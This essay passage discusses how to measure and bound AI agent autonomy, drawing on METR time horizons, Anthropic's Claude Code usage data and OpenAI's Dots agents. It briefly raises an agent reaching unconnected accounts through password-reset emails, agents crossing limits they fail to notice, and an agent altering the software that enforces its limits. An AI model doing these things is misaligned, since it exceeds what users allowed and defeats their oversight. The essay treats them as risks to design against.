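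ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time horizon scale is uneven. Tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

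A larger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference is probably because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The horizon is therefore good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but a company still has to test an agent on its own work before giving the agent a wider scope.

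### How much autonomy people give their agents

METR's tests involve no supervisor, so they can't show how people share work with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies this using two sets of data. The first is 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its Claude models. The second is whole sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and nobody read the conversations.

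Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works alone between starting and stopping, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling a little. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models. Agents have changed a lot since then, so the figures are more useful for showing this pattern than for describing agents in late 2026.

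New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session.

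This evidence suggests that a single figure for autonomy would have been misleading. Experienced users used automatic approval more, which gave the agent more autonomy, but they also interrupted it more often, which gave it less. A description that includes the human's role can record both behaviors.

Risk and autonomy also varied separately. Claude rated groups of similar actions on both, from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did afterwards.

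### Dots, an agent without a fixed scope

The refund agent's scope is easy to write down because one company chose its job, tools and limits. A personal agent's scope is harder to write down. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts and services its user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

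So OpenAI can't state one scope for all Dots. If a user can choose whether to connect each of ten accounts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Access to one account can also give access to others. Many websites send new passwords by email, so an agent with access to the user's email could in principle reach accounts the user never meant to connect.

The tasks are just as open. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that the price of a television the user bought has dropped by $300, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it spots a clash in the schedule for a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, which affects the weekend of volunteers who have not signed up for a Dot.

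Even the human's role depends on the action. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that users in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, describes the same agents as able to work "without any supervision or assistance". Both descriptions may be right, since watching an internet bill for price rises needs no approval. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would not show that difference.

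A user could still write a decent scope statement for one Dot, such as "It may read my email but must ask before sending anything, may spend up to $50 a week on groceries, and may never touch my bank account." Few people will do this. The company could do much of it for them by showing, each time they connect an account, what else the agent will be able to do.

### Work that nobody can list

Dots are an example of the general objection that the most valuable work is open-ended and nobody can list it in advance. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to find out why sales fell in March. She can't list the steps, because if she knew them she would probably know the answer.

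She can limit the agent's effects instead. She can give it a read-only copy of the sales records, $50 for computing, and a Friday deadline, but no email account. Within those limits, it can try anything. Many companies already set similar limits. Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls in its study came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't prevent the harm a wrong answer can cause. If the agent's report is wrong but persuasive, the owner may drop a profitable product. Somebody has to be able to judge the report, and that depends on the human's role rather than the agent's scope.

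For now, open-ended work is also where agents most need that help. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Both results could be out of date within months. A company that saw better ones could then widen its agent's scope, just as the shop might raise its refund limit.

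### Limits that an agent doesn't notice

A limit is useless if the agent crosses it without detecting it. Robotaxis have this problem with flooded streets, and an AI agent's limits are often harder to detect. I think this is the most serious objection, and the answer depends on the kind of limit.

Other software can enforce some limits whether or not the agent notices them. The shop's refund system can block any payment over $200, and an agent without the password to the bank account can't spend from it by mistake. Limits on money, account access and running time all work this way, as long as the agent can't change the software that enforces them.

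Other limits take judgement. Suppose the refund agent should pass on to staff any claim that involves an injury, and a customer writes that the kettle "gave my son a nasty surprise". Only the agent sees the message before the claim is settled, so it has to recognise that this might mean a burn. If 100 injury claims arrive in a month and the agent recognises 90, it will wrongly settle the other 10. Staff who check a random 5% of its decisions have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of these. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89%, but staff then have four times as many decisions to check.

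Some evidence suggests that agents can tell when they are unsure. In the Anthropic study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have been stopping at the right moments, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were poor judges of when to ask. It therefore seems wise to turn as many limits as possible into ones that other software can enforce, and to keep an agent away from jobs where missing a limit that software can't enforce would do serious harm.

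### One number or a long list?

A level is easier to remember than a table with nine rows. Zheng and colleagues wrote their method for a company where lawyers and risk managers also have to use it, and they warn that people may apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. Ordinary users already struggle to understand an agent's limits. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do and when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

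Liu and colleagues try to combine the detail of twelve dimensions with the simplicity of a single rating by sorting agents into three risk tiers. Each dimension is scored from 1 to 3, and an agent that scores 3 on just one, perhaps because nobody can undo its actions, goes in the highest tier even if it scores 1 on the other eleven. Averaging would hide that serious risk, because the agent's mean score would be only 1.17. The drawback is that too many agents may end up in the top tier. If every dimension had an independent one in five chance of a 3 (an invented figure), 93% of agents would land there, and the tier would no longer help anyone choose between them.

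A single number is also less informative than it seems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether a rise from 40 to 50 on a test is as large an improvement as a rise from 50 to 60. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, a familiar unit, but people still often misread it, according to MIT Technology Review (relayed by Newsroom America).

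The engineers who run the refund agent need every row of the table, and an auditor probably does too. A customer needs only one sentence, which the shop could print on its returns page: "A computer settles claims of up to $200, and a person decides the rest."
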